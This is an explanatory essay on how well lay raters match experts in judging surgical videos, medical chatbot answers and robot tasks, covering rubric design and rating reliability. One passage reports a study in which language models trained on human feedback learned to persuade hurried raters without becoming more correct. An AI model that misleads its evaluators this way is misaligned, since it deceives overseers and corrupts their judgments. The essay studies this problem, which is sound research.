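Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, studied the removal of the gullet to treat cancer, one of the more difficult operations in surgery. They cut eight recordings, averaging three and a half hours, into eight clips each, one for each phase of the operation. Two experts and about 31 crowd workers scored each of the 64 clips on GOALS. The same two experts then watched each full recording and scored it on a scale written for this operation, which covers how well the surgeon exposed the area, carried out each phase and avoided mishaps, and how good the finished result was.

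Both groups gave the clips an average of 14.34 points out of 20, but they hardly agreed on which clips were better. The intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.18, far below 0.5, Koo and Li's threshold for "moderate" reliability. The experts' scores ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, and the crowd's from 12.8 to 15.6. The crowd's range is narrower partly because the mean of 31 scores varies less by chance than the mean of two, but averages also bunch together in the middle when raters cannot tell good work from bad.

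The table compares each group's general skill scores with other information about the operations. The last row uses the 64 phases, and the other rows use only the eight operations.

| Correlation of the general skill score with | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| The surgical team's experience | −0.09 | 0.29 |
| Blood loss | −0.81 | −0.39 |
| Operating time | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Experts' procedure-specific score, whole operation | 0.76 | 0.19 |
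| Experts' procedure-specific score, phase by phase | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The experts' general scores matched the procedure-specific ones far better than the crowd's did. This comparison favours the experts, because the same two people filled in both forms and a good overall impression of a surgeon would raise both scores. Blood loss is a fairer check, although the experts may have seen the bleeding on the video. With eight operations, even large differences are uncertain. The crowd's correlation of 0.19 has a 95% interval of −0.59 to 0.79, and the experts' 0.76 has one of 0.12 to 0.95. The phase-by-phase correlations have narrower intervals, −0.23 to 0.26 for the crowd and 0.23 to 0.63 for the experts.

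The general scale did not work well for the experts either. Ketel and colleagues predicted beforehand how strong each of 36 correlations would be, and required 27 to fall in the expected range. Five did for the crowd's scores and 20 for the experts'. Four of the experts' misses were correlations with blood loss that were stronger than predicted, so the count slightly understates how well the experts did. But neither group's scores followed the team's experience. All the surgeons were consultants from one team of four, so there may have been little difference in skill to find.

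Olsen and colleagues included surgeons with a wider range of experience, recording 15 of them as they performed three parts of a prostate removal on a simulator. Five were trainees who had never operated with a robot, five had experience of other robotic operations, and five regularly performed robotic prostate removals. The lay raters were 149 volunteers from a Danish patients' association, with a median age of 65. They received an explanation of the scale and of the purpose of each part of the operation, along with an illustration of the anatomy. Each volunteer scored ten five-minute videos. Two experienced surgeons scored all 45 videos after practising on other videos until they agreed on how to score them.

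The surgeons' scores separated the trainees from the specialists (p = 0.02) but did not separate the trainees from the middle group. The lay scores separated trainees from specialists on only one of the three parts (p = 0.03). The researchers made nine such comparisons, and nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance more than a third of the time.

After each video, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to operate on them. They said yes for 49% of the trainees' videos, 52% of the middle group's and 52% of the specialists'. Their trust had no detectable connection with the surgeon's ability to do the operation.

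Inter-rater reliability was 0.29 for the lay raters and 0.61 for the surgeons. If 0.29 is the reliability of a single volunteer's scores, the average across the 33 or so volunteers who scored each video was already stable, and recruiting more would have changed it little.

The volunteers found the task difficult and doubted that their ratings were good enough. The 12 who did not want to do it again differed from the surgeons' scores by an average of 4.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the 123 who did. Perhaps these 12 had a better sense of what they could not judge, but Olsen and colleagues can only speculate, and with so few people the difference may not mean much.

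### Is dexterity easier to see than correctness?

One explanation for these mixed results is that lay raters can judge how skillfully a surgeon handles the instruments but not whether the surgeon is doing the right thing with them. Anyone can see an instrument waver or overshoot, but a rater needs to know anatomy to recognize that the surgeon is about to cut the wrong duct.

Computer analysis of surgical video suggests that much of the information about a surgeon's skill is in the movement of the tools, where a lay viewer could find it too. In *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to distinguish skilled from less skilled surgeons in 99 videos of one step of cataract surgery. Training it to focus on the instrument tips helped it classify videos from a separate collection. At its best,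 the network would rank a randomly chosen skilled performance above a less skilled one 88% of the time.

The best test of the second half concerns the critical view of safety in gallbladder surgery, the three conditions a surgeon should meet before cutting. For *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017) collected 160 videos from public websites and trimmed each to a minute or less, so that it ended when the surgeon cut or clipped something. Crowd workers watched a tutorial on the three conditions and then scored both the view and general skill. *Concordance between crowd workers and faculty experts*, a conference abstract on the same method, reports that workers also needed a good record and had to pass an attention test. Five experts scored 40 of the videos.

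The crowd's scores for the critical view correlated with the experts' at 0.89, which would be unlikely if lay raters could not judge correctness. Good technique and a good view tend to go together, so the workers could have achieved part of that correlation by giving high marks to any surgeon who looked skilful. But the experts' own scores for general skill and for the view correlated at only 0.71. A crowd that ignored the tutorial and judged only general skill, as well as the experts did, would have reached about the same figure, so the workers were probably applying the three conditions.

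The crowd and the experts both placed 16 videos in the top group for general skill. A satisfactory view needed at least 5 points out of 6, but the crowd gave these videos an average of 3.8 and the experts 3.6, and only two of the 16 were satisfactory. Lay raters who had the right instructions noticed that a deft surgeon had skipped a safety step, but with only the general skill scale, they would have put the same surgeon near the top. Some of these surgeons may have shown the full view before the clip began, but that would have misled the experts as well.

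The oesophagectomy results contradict the other half of the explanation, because they show that lay raters cannot always judge dexterity. Crowd workers there judged only general qualities, and their ratings did not match the experts' on any of them. The intraclass correlation was 0.09 for depth perception, 0.23 for use of both hands, 0.19 for efficiency and −0.08 for gentleness with tissue.

A better explanation is that lay raters cannot judge efficiency without knowing what the surgeon is trying to do. In a peg exercise, the purpose of every movement is obvious, so a clumsy one stands out. When a surgeon picks slowly at tissue deep in the chest, a lay viewer cannot tell whether this is hesitation or proper care around a major blood vessel. The critical view, by contrast, consists of three things that should be on screen at a known moment, and a tutorial can describe them.

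This explanation also fits most of the other results. Crowds did well on stitching the bladder to the urethra, where a viewer can see each stitch go in. *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed* (Conti, Brubaker and colleagues, 2018) compared scores from 487 crowd workers and five specialists for trainees breaking up kidney stones with a laser. The crowd's scores correlated with the specialists' only for retrieving the stones (0.60), which has an obvious goal. The results from Olsen and colleagues' volunteers are harder to explain, since the volunteers had read what each part of the operation was for. Perhaps a brief description of the purpose is not enough when a rater cannot recognise the anatomy on the screen.

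General medical experience does not seem to bring lay raters' scores closer to surgeons'. Among Olsen and colleagues' volunteers, the 25 with a healthcare education, mostly as care workers and nurses, gave scores slightly further from the surgeons' than the other volunteers did. Surgical training may matter more than practice at scoring. In *Concordance between expert and nonexpert ratings* (2020), surgeons who were not experts in evaluating trainees gave much the same scores as surgeons who were.

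Lay raters also have trouble combining what they see into an overall rating. Deal, Scully and colleagues (2020), in *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance*, filmed 32 operations by trainees. The supervising surgeons scored each trainee's technique and overall performance straight after the operation, and 35 to 50 crowd workers did the same from an edited video. For keyhole operations, the supervisors' technique and overall scores correlated at 0.93, while the crowd's correlated at −0.06, even though the workers had a tutorial on the overall scale.

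The supervisors' figure may be too high, because people who fill in two forms about the same trainee in one sitting tend to give similar answers. The supervisors had also been in the room and knew how much help the trainee had needed, which an edited video may not show. Even so, the crowd must have based its overall scores on something other than the technique it had just rated. Deal, Scully and colleagues suggest using crowds to rate technique and supervisors to rate overall performance.

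Commercial crowd rating still has these problems. Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, submitted 70 videos of operations by 48 surgeons to C-SATS, whose reviewers they describe as trained non-expert medical personnel. On gallbladder removals, trainees averaged 20.21 points out of 25 and practising surgeons 20.25. On hernia repairs, the averages were 20.45 and 20.46. Scores rose with the number of operations a surgeon had performed, but this correlation came from practising surgeons who had done more than 50. Among surgeons who had done fewer than 50, for whom feedback would be most useful, the correlation was not significant.

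C-SATS told Laverty and colleagues that its reviewers' reliability was above 0.9 but could not disclose the supporting data. If the figure is right, the reviewers agreed closely on scores that did not distinguish a trainee from a qualified surgeon. The scale also did not include the critical view of safety, which a tutorial had taught the 2017 crowd to judge.

### When the specialist's work is an AI's answer

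A lay reader has less to judge by in a chatbot's answer to a medical question than in a surgical video, because there are no movements to watch and checking the content requires medical knowledge. But anyone can judge whether the answer is clear and sounds convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human feedback to answer questions and write programs, then had people with limited time check the results. After training, the models convinced these raters more often but were not right more often. They attribute this to the training reward being an imperfect stand-in for correctness, which let the models learn to exploit the weaknesses of the people judging them.

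To test this, they also trained models directly on correctness, rewarding them only for a right answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, as expected, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model had not been rewarded for explaining its answers well, so its explanations were unconvincing and raters tended to answer "unsure". Raters with little time were evidently judging the explanation because they could not establish whether the answer was right. Training on their approval would have favoured the persuasive model over the accurate one.

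*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten lay people and five physicians rate chatbots' answers to medical questions phrased as a patient might ask them. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, potential harm, and whether the answer conveyed the right degree of urgency. Their scores differed clearly between chatbots, and ChatGPT did best on all four measures. The lay raters scored every chatbot favourably and hardly distinguished between them.

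Lay raters found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, possibly because fuller answers contain more technical detail. With Google's Gemini, lay raters had more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate, so their impressions did reflect some of the answers' quality. But the relationship between lay and physician ratings depended on the chatbot, and a developer would not know in advance whether it was positive or negative.

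Fifteen raters are too few to support firm conclusions. Half of the lay raters were studying for a bachelor's degree, their average age was about 25, and most of the physicians were still in specialist training. The two groups also answered different questions, with the lay raters scoring qualities such as trust and ease of understanding. Patients are good judges of whether an answer is easy to understand, but it would be a mistake to expect that training a chatbot on that judgment would improve the medical quality of its answers.

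### When the experts disagree

All these comparisons treat the experts as correct, but experts also disagree with one another, and that limits how well any lay rater can appear to do. A standard formula from the theory of testing shows by how much. If two groups' errors are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{lay}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{expert}}}$$

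Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the two groups would show if neither set of averages contained any noise. Suppose the 0.61 that Olsen and colleagues report is the reliability of the two surgeons' average. If a lay crowd judged every video perfectly, $r_{\text{true}}$ and the crowd's reliability would both be 1, but its scores would correlate with the surgeons' at only $\sqrt{0.61}$, or 0.78. Much of the noise in the surgeons' scores may have been a difference in strictness, because one surgeon tended to mark several points lower than the other.

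In the kidney-stone study, an extreme case, the five specialists hardly agreed with each other, with an intraclass correlation below 0.001 for their overall scores. The average of five such raters has a reliability of at most 0.005, so even a perfect crowd could be expected to correlate with it at no more than about 0.07. The crowd's failure to match the specialists' overall scores is therefore not evidence against lay raters. Conti and colleagues reasonably concluded that this kind of video was unsuitable for judging trainees.

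Expert disagreement also affects ratings of AI answers. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five language models had answered 200 clinical questions correctly. Any two physicians gave the same verdict 84% of the time on average, and Cohen's kappa was 0.61. If every verdict is either right or wrong and physicians make mistakes independently, each of them must be right about 91% of the time to produce that agreement:

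$$0.91^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.84$$

A rater who was always right would therefore match any one physician on only 91% of answers. A developer who scored lay raters against a single physician would count the other 9% as the raters' mistakes.

Kappa is more informative than raw agreement here because some of the models were usually wrong. One model got only 13.6% of its answers right, and two physicians who each passed that share at random would still agree about 76% of the time, mostly by failing the same answers. The ten physicians agreed far less about how difficult each question was (0.21 on a scale similar to kappa) than about whether the answers were correct. People who rate robots likewise seem to agree more about whether a task succeeded than about how well the robot did it.

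An additional expert opinion can settle many of the disputes. In an extension of the German study, one more physician's rating resolved 2,537 of 2,770 unresolved verdicts. A developer can therefore save money by asking for another opinion only where the first ones conflict. The majority verdict can still be wrong.

Some reports of high agreement among experts use a loose standard. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), three cancer physicians rated answers to patients' questions from 1 to 5. The answers came from three language models and from medical social workers. *Cancer-Myth* describes the physicians' agreement as high because their highest and lowest ratings were no more than two points apart on more than 80% of the paragraphs. By this standard, a 3 and a 5 count as agreement. Three people choosing numbers at random would meet it 52% of the time, and three who never went below 3 would always meet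 it.

Checking ratings against patient outcomes avoids depending on expert opinion. Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, studied 164 robotic operations on the stomach, gullet, liver and pancreas. Expert surgeons' skill scores did not predict complications, but the length of the operation did, with each extra hour associated with about 52% higher odds. Long operations are often the difficult ones, and a general skill score does not account for the difficulty of the case. Most of the scores were also within a point of 19.9 out of 25, which left little variation with which to predict complications.

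In *Feasibility of expert and crowd-sourced review of intraoperative video for quality improvement*, raters watched videos of surgeons connecting patients' ureters, the tubes from the kidneys, to a new outlet for urine. Ten of the connections later narrowed, and eight on the other side of the same patients did not. Neither five experienced surgeons nor 2,142 crowd workers could predict which would narrow. With only 18 videos, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and some narrowing may have causes that aren't visible on video.

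A larger project did find some connection between a crowd's ratings and patients' recovery. UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017), a conference report, describes how 285 crowd workers scored 29 surgeons on stitching the bladder to the urethra. The researchers compared the top and bottom quarters, 15 surgeons in all, using a registry of 2,256 patients and adjusting for the patients' risk. Patients of the top-rated surgeons were less likely to need a catheter put back in or to return to hospital, but no less likely to lose too much blood. The comparison left out the 14 surgeons in the middle, whose crowd scores are the hardest to tell apart.

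## Splitting a judgment into questions a lay rater can answer

Crowd workers scored gallbladder operations well once a tutorial had taught them which three conditions to look for on the screen. When other crowd workers rated trainees' overall performance in keyhole operations, their ratings were almost unrelated to the technique they had just scored. A developer can therefore work out what determines whether a robot did well, and ask lay raters only about the parts that an untrained person can see and understand. Specialists and measuring instruments can answer the rest.

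### Four steps and a robot waiter

Suppose a four-legged robot carries a tray of water glasses from a kitchen to a table where people are sitting, and a developer wants to know whether each delivery was good. Real robots already do similar work. *Hold My Beer* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that walks with an almost full cup of water, and *SEEC* (2025) describes one that carries a plate without spilling.

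The developer starts by listing everything the verdict depends on. An engineer and a future customer should both help, because a lay rater is unlikely to think of the joints and the customer may care about things the engineer overlooks. Each item needs precise wording. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of the three people watching thought it had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded. The criterion "poured the ice into the sink and put the cup back without tipping it over" would have settled the matter, but "poured the ice into the sink" alone would not.

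Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criteria and someone else apply them, because a second person will run into any gaps in the wording. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), the three people who scored the robots had also written the scoring list. This probably made their scoring more consistent, but they could not have found out whether the list made sense to someone relying on the wording alone.

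The next step is to mark which questions require knowledge of the robot's body, its dynamics or the standards of the field.

The developer then sends each question to a lay rater, a briefed rater, a specialist or an instrument, a choice that depends on cost as well as knowledge. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robots and finds that the cheap, fast ones generally reveal less about whether the robot did its task. A person's verdict closely reflects the purpose of the task, but it is slow and expensive to get. A programmed rule is cheap to apply, but it works only if it describes the task properly and the sensor readings are right.

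| Question about the delivery | What the answer requires | Who or what answers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot reach the right table? | Knowing which table it was meant to reach | Lay rater, with a picture of the table |
| Did anything spill? | A clear view of the water | Lay rater, with close-ups from before and after |
| Did the robot touch a person? | Seeing any contact from more than one side | Lay rater, with two camera views |
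| Did the robot stumble? | Knowing how this robot normally walks | Briefed rater, who has watched normal and faulty walking |
| Was the robot at serious risk of falling? | Understanding its balance and how it recovers | Specialist, with video and sensor records |
| Was a joint near its limit? | The joint angles and the permitted range | Instrument: a program that reads the robot's log |

A developer can often make a question easier by changing what the rater sees. Anyone might miss a small spill in a video of a moving tray. In *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026), the researchers dyed the water red and stood the cup in a larger container that caught any spilled water. A rater then only has to look for pink water at the bottom of the container.

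Programs can also measure how steadily a robot carries something. *SEEC* calculates the acceleration of the robot's hand from its recorded positions. Acceleration measures the risk of a spill, but a jerky delivery with half-full glasses may spill nothing, so the developer should treat the risk of a spill and whether one happened as separate questions.

The question about the joints takes the least work to answer, although it sounds the most technical. If a knee can turn through 120 degrees and an engineer defines "near" as within 5% of that range, a program can flag every moment when the knee is within 6 degrees of either end. The developer needs the engineer only once, to choose the threshold. The developer also has to specify which limit the question refers to, because a motor can overheat while the joint is in the middle of its range. *RoboEval* (2025) similarly uses programs to measure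 jerkiness and count collisions and dropped objects.

Last, the developer decides how to combine the answers. A simple rule is to pass a delivery only if every answer is good. Adding up points would be a mistake here, because a robot that never left the kitchen would spill nothing, touch nobody and keep its joints within their limits, and so score five out of six. *RLMM-Flow* (2026) uses a similar pass-or-fail rule for a robot arm on a moving base. A run succeeds only if the arm's end finishes within 4 cm and 20 degrees of its target and the robot has not collided with anything or broken a motion limit along the way.

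The developer should keep the separate answers even after combining them, because they show what needs fixing. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three programs that controlled a pancake-making robot, one served the pancake in only 4 of 23 attempts. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time but had trouble lifting it afterwards, which the success rate alone would not show.

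### The instructions for the 2017 contractors

Christiano and colleagues made many such decisions before their contractors saw a clip. An appendix to their paper reproduces the instructions, which are a useful model because they address problems that any rating project will have.

The instructions define which part of the body raters should watch. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this "center" is the joint closest to the pointy end. For Walker, which has two legs, it is the joint where the three limbs meet. Raters can then follow the motion of a single point, which is the kind of motion people judge best, instead of wondering whether a robot that falls forwards has "moved".

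The instructions also rank the priorities. Hopper's centre should move to the right, and moving left is worse than staying still. If two clips are roughly tied on this, raters should choose the one with the higher centre. With this ranking, raters don't have to decide how many centimetres of height are worth one centimetre of distance, but they still have to decide what "roughly tied" means. If one robot travels 10% further and the other hops twice as high, two careful raters could follow the instructions and choose different clips.

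Under the instructions for a robot arm that reaches towards a target, a clip in which the arm is near the target for a while and far away for a while is worse than one in which it stays at an intermediate distance throughout. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. Their average distances are equal, but the average squared distance is 2 for the first arm and 1 for the second. The contractors were in effect penalizing squared distance without needing to know any mathematics.

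Other rules cover clips that are hard to judge. If the player in an Atari game is already dead when the clip starts, the rater should treat the play as average, but a clip that might show the player dying is bad. If one pendulum is upright and the other is off the screen, the rater should prefer the visible one. Without such rules, each contractor would have judged these cases differently, which would have added noise to the reward model's training data.

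The researchers had made the decisions that required knowledge of robots, so the contractors didn't have to. But each comparison still produced a single answer, so if a rater chose a Hopper clip, the reward model received no information about whether the choice was based on distance or height.

### Comparing clips on several criteria

One way to keep that information is to ask about each criterion separately. Yuan and colleagues include this in their rating software as "attribute feedback". The developer names the attributes in advance, such as a walking robot's speed, stride length and posture, and the rater says which of two clips is better on each or marks them as equal. If the first clip is faster but the second has better posture, the software records (1, 0) for speed and (0, 1) for posture, whereas a single overall choice would lose one of those answers.

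Named attributes can still be hard for lay raters to judge. For *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (2019), five crowd workers rated each of 720 videos of a robot arm, using the keywords "incomplete", "inefficient" and "unsafe". Lay raters can see whether a task is incomplete, but they may not know what an efficient movement looks like for that arm or which movements are dangerous.

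In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also let raters name their own criteria in ordinary language and then compare clips on each one. In one task, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate. One clip might show the robot picking up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another might show it using the spatula but dropping the toast. It is hard to say which is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic and which does less damage. The researchers collected 1,477 comparisons from 295 pairs of clips, under 41 labels.

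The reward model takes the name of the criterion as part of its input, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing. For a criterion $l$, the usual formula becomes

$$P(\text{rater prefers clip 1 on } l) = \frac{e^{R_1(l)}}{e^{R_1(l)} + e^{R_2(l)}}$$

where $R_1(l)$ and $R_2(l)$ are the two clips' predicted scores on that criterion. The robot's control program trains on recordings labelled with all these scores, and the developer can then ask it for behaviour that scores highly on each.

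For the other three tasks, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance. The table compares the success rates of the resulting robots with those of robots trained on one overall preference per pair.

| Task | Several criteria per pair | One overall preference, same number of pairs | One overall preference, more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% |
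| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Putting a cube in the right bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% |

Separate criteria did better on every task, even when the raters who gave overall preferences saw more clips. The cube task favours separate criteria because the researchers designed it to test whether they could direct the robot to a particular bowl, which a single quality score cannot specify. Without that task, separate criteria still average 73% success, compared with 39% for the better of the two alternatives. Each success rate comes from only about 20 attempts. In a simulated task of putting two objects into boxes, the advantage was small and could be due to chance (84% against 79%).

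Each answer took a little over half as long to collect as an overall preference, because raters watched each pair once and then answered several questions about it. A rater who answers five questions per pair therefore spends about 2.7 times as long on each pair as one who gives only an overall preference.

As the robot got better at folding shorts, the raters went from judging mostly whether each fold had happened at all to judging wrinkles and alignment. Torne and colleagues credit this shift to letting raters write their own criteria, but they also list the criteria for this task among those fixed in advance. The raters apparently changed which criteria they used, without inventing new ones. A developer could probably get the same benefit from a fixed list that starts with easy questions and includes some that matter only once the robot is competent.

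This does not show that lay raters can choose good criteria, because the paper does not describe its raters as untrained. But a person needs no knowledge of robots to object to fingers on toast, and an engineer might not have thought of that objection. Letting raters choose their own criteria seems most useful in a small first round, so that the developer can learn what people notice before writing the final list.

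### Lists that specialists write and others apply

For work with professional standards, a specialist can write the questions once and let other people or programs answer them. Researchers who test language models call this list of scoring questions a rubric. In most research since 2025, AI models have applied the rubrics, so the research provides more evidence about whether specialists can put their standards into words than about lay raters.

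A written criterion can apparently keep most of its meaning when its author is not there to explain it. For *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts and several AI models checked answers to 101 professional tasks against expert-written criteria, marking each criterion as met or not. The better models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 and 0.59, respectively). But the experts still disagreed fairly often, so written criteria did not remove the need for judgment.

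Simple answers seem to help. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that AI judges matched people much better when both gave yes-or-no answers (0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match) than when both could also give partial credit (0.53 to 0.57). Most of that improvement could come from having fewer options, since guessing evenly would score roughly 0.50 with two equally common options and 0.33 with three. Yes-or-no answers still did better relative to guessing.

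The specialist's part is easy to underestimate. *RubricBench* (2026) found that AI judges were less accurate at choosing the better of two answers when they used their own criteria than when they used criteria written by people, and giving the models more computation did not close the gap. A lay rater probably also judges less accurately when working out the criteria alone.

Lay raters could check the surgeons' three conditions in the gallbladder study because each describes something a person can see. A criterion such as "cites the right precedent" is just as short, but a lay rater could check it only if the specialist also supplied the precedent.

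### How mistakes add up

People answer five of the six questions about the robot waiter. If each answer is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, all five are right with probability $0.95^5$, or about 77%. The developer can improve on this by asking three raters each question and taking the majority answer. If one rater is right with probability $p$, the majority of three is right with probability

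$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.95$ this is 0.99275, and all five majority answers are right about 96% of the time.

| Accuracy of one answer | All five right with one rater each | All five right with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 96% |
| 90% | 59% | 87% |
| 80% | 33% | 58% |

Asking three raters each question takes 15 answers per delivery instead of five. But if the first two raters agree, a third cannot change the result. At 95% accuracy, two raters disagree 9.5% of the time, so a developer who asks a third only when the first two disagree needs about 10.5 answers per delivery on average and gets the same majorities.

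Results from real robots suggest that 95% is a realistic accuracy for clear questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a separate group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 robot runs. Their answers differed from the original evaluators' on 6.25% of the rubric questions. If these were yes-or-no questions and both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was right about 97% of the time. The two groups disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded in only 2.31% of cases, so smaller questions are not always easier.

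How the answers are combined determines which mistakes matter. If a delivery passes only when every answer is good, one mistaken answer fails a perfect delivery. With one rater per question, 23% of perfect deliveries fail this way. A delivery with one real fault passes only if the rater misses that fault and the other four answers are right, which happens about 4% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three raters on each question reduces these figures to 3.6% and 0.7%. A developer may welcome this caution in a safety test, but with one rater per question, a flawless robot would appear to succeed only 77% of the time.

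### Where splitting goes wrong

These figures all assume that raters make mistakes independently. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that comes from a belief or a camera view the raters share. Suppose that on each question a problem such as the camera hiding part of the tray makes all three raters wrong together in 3% of cases, and that the rest of each rater's 5% error rate is independent. The chance that all five majority answers are right then falls from 96% to 85%. No number of extra raters could raise it above 86%, so a second camera would help more.

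Clearer wording can also produce agreement without accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people. In *Rubricon* (2026), eight runs of the same AI judge agreed on 97.2% of criteria, so a majority vote across runs would mostly repeat the judge's mistakes.

A list of questions may leave something out. People who wrote their own rubrics for the business cases in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) listed 10.7 criteria on average, and the average difference in length between two lists was 3.6 criteria. On one case, scores ranged from 0% to 100% depending on whose rubric was used. In the waiter example, the list has no question about whether the robot blocked the way to the door, so lay raters could answer all six questions correctly without anyone learning that it had.

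Raters also find it hard to judge omissions in the work itself. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to rate answers to patients' questions, either as a whole or one sentence at a time. With either method, the physicians agreed poorly about whether an answer had communicated the risks, because they first had to work out what it should have mentioned. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks. Once a specialist has listed a warning against taking a drug with alcohol, a lay rater could check whether an answer includes it.

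Other qualities disappear when the developer divides the work into pieces. The table gives the physicians' agreement on a version of kappa.

| Quality | Rating the whole answer | Rating one sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |

A physician can check a sentence about a dose against medical knowledge, but may need to read the rest of the answer to tell whether the sentence is relevant. The figure of 0.90 probably makes the sentence method look better than it is, because this version of kappa is high whenever nearly every sentence is correct, as these were. The fall in agreement on relevance is harder to dismiss. Sentence ratings also took almost twice as long, though rating three sentences from each answer instead of six gave similar results in about half the time.

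Actions can depend on one another in the same way. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wanted a robot to push a bowl without touching the table, so they wrote a rule that the robot's hand must stay above a certain height whenever its sensor registers contact. A robot that misses the bowl never breaks this rule. The waiter can safely move fast in an empty corridor or pass close to a person slowly, but passing close to a person fast is dangerous. If the rater answers separate questions about speed and distance for the whole delivery, the answers won't show whether the robot was fast and close at the same time. The developer has to ask about the combination, for example whether the robot ever came within arm's reach of someone while moving faster than walking pace.

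Even with a complete list of questions and accurate answers, someone has to decide how much each question matters. *Shades of Success* (2026) notes that combining measures such as time, smoothness and collisions requires choices about how to scale and weight them. Suppose one robot delivers the tray in 30 seconds and spills 10 ml, while another takes 50 seconds and spills nothing. The first is better only if a customer would rather lose a millilitre of water than wait two more seconds. Customers can make that choice, but they cannot say how many seconds of waiting a reduction in knee-joint wear is worth, because that depends on how soon the joint will fail and what the repair will cost.

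A combined score can also hide disagreement about the parts. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), raters scoring students' economics answers disagreed on most individual criteria but agreed more on the total. Differences partly cancel out in a total, so two raters can give a student the same mark for different reasons. The separate scores need to be reliable if they are used to identify what the student did well.

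### The case for one overall verdict

A good judge may recognise quality without being able to list what it consists of. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, under instructions that asked for more or less depth, precision and nuance. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer against a rubric written by legal experts. For others, they chose the better of two answers.

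Overall choices matched the intended order better than rubric scores did. Lawyers who compared two answers picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while it received the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers pooled the judgments for each task, the ranking's correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and only 0.150 for rubrics. A comparison took less than two minutes, while a rubric score took almost five.

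Length explains much of this. The better answers tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they had reversed which answer was longer. From these they estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If the same share applies to the overall figure, removing it would leave the comparisons at about 56%, close to the rubric's 54% and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, though, because a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions and so may be better.

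The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to telling the answers apart. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. If the criterion is whether an answer mentions a clause, a shallow discussion of the clause scores the same as a thorough one. This is a good reason to write better criteria, but it does not show that all lists would fail.

These judges were lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, and their overall impressions drew on knowledge that the rubric may have left out. A lay rater lacks this knowledge, so their impression of a legal answer may depend even more on length and style. Length and style can sway experts too. In *CQA-Eval*, physicians gave the short answers written by other physicians 0.78 for correctness (on a scale from 0 to 1) when they rated whole answers, and 0.99 when they rated the same answers sentence by sentence.

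A list of questions also lets the developer check the reasons for a score, which is hard with thousands of overall preferences. If a robot waiter fails, the separate answers show whether it spilled the water or went to the wrong table, and an engineer can challenge any answer that conflicts with the robot's log.

Rubrics and overall comparisons can work together. *ResearchQA* (2025) gave AI judges a rubric to use while choosing the better of two answers overall. With the rubric, the gap between the best judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other narrowed from 12.7 percentage points to 9.6. Yang and colleagues likewise suggest using a rubric to prepare people for a comparison rather than to produce scores.

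An overall question can help find what the list has missed, as long as it does not decide the result. The developer might ask lay raters which delivery they would rather have received, and why, before the separate questions, so that the list does not steer their answer. If many raters prefer the delivery that did worse on the list, their reasons may reveal a missing criterion, such as how close the robot stood while people took their glasses. The reasons may also reveal a false belief about the robot, in which case the developer should explain how it works before changing the list.

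## Showing and telling raters how the system works

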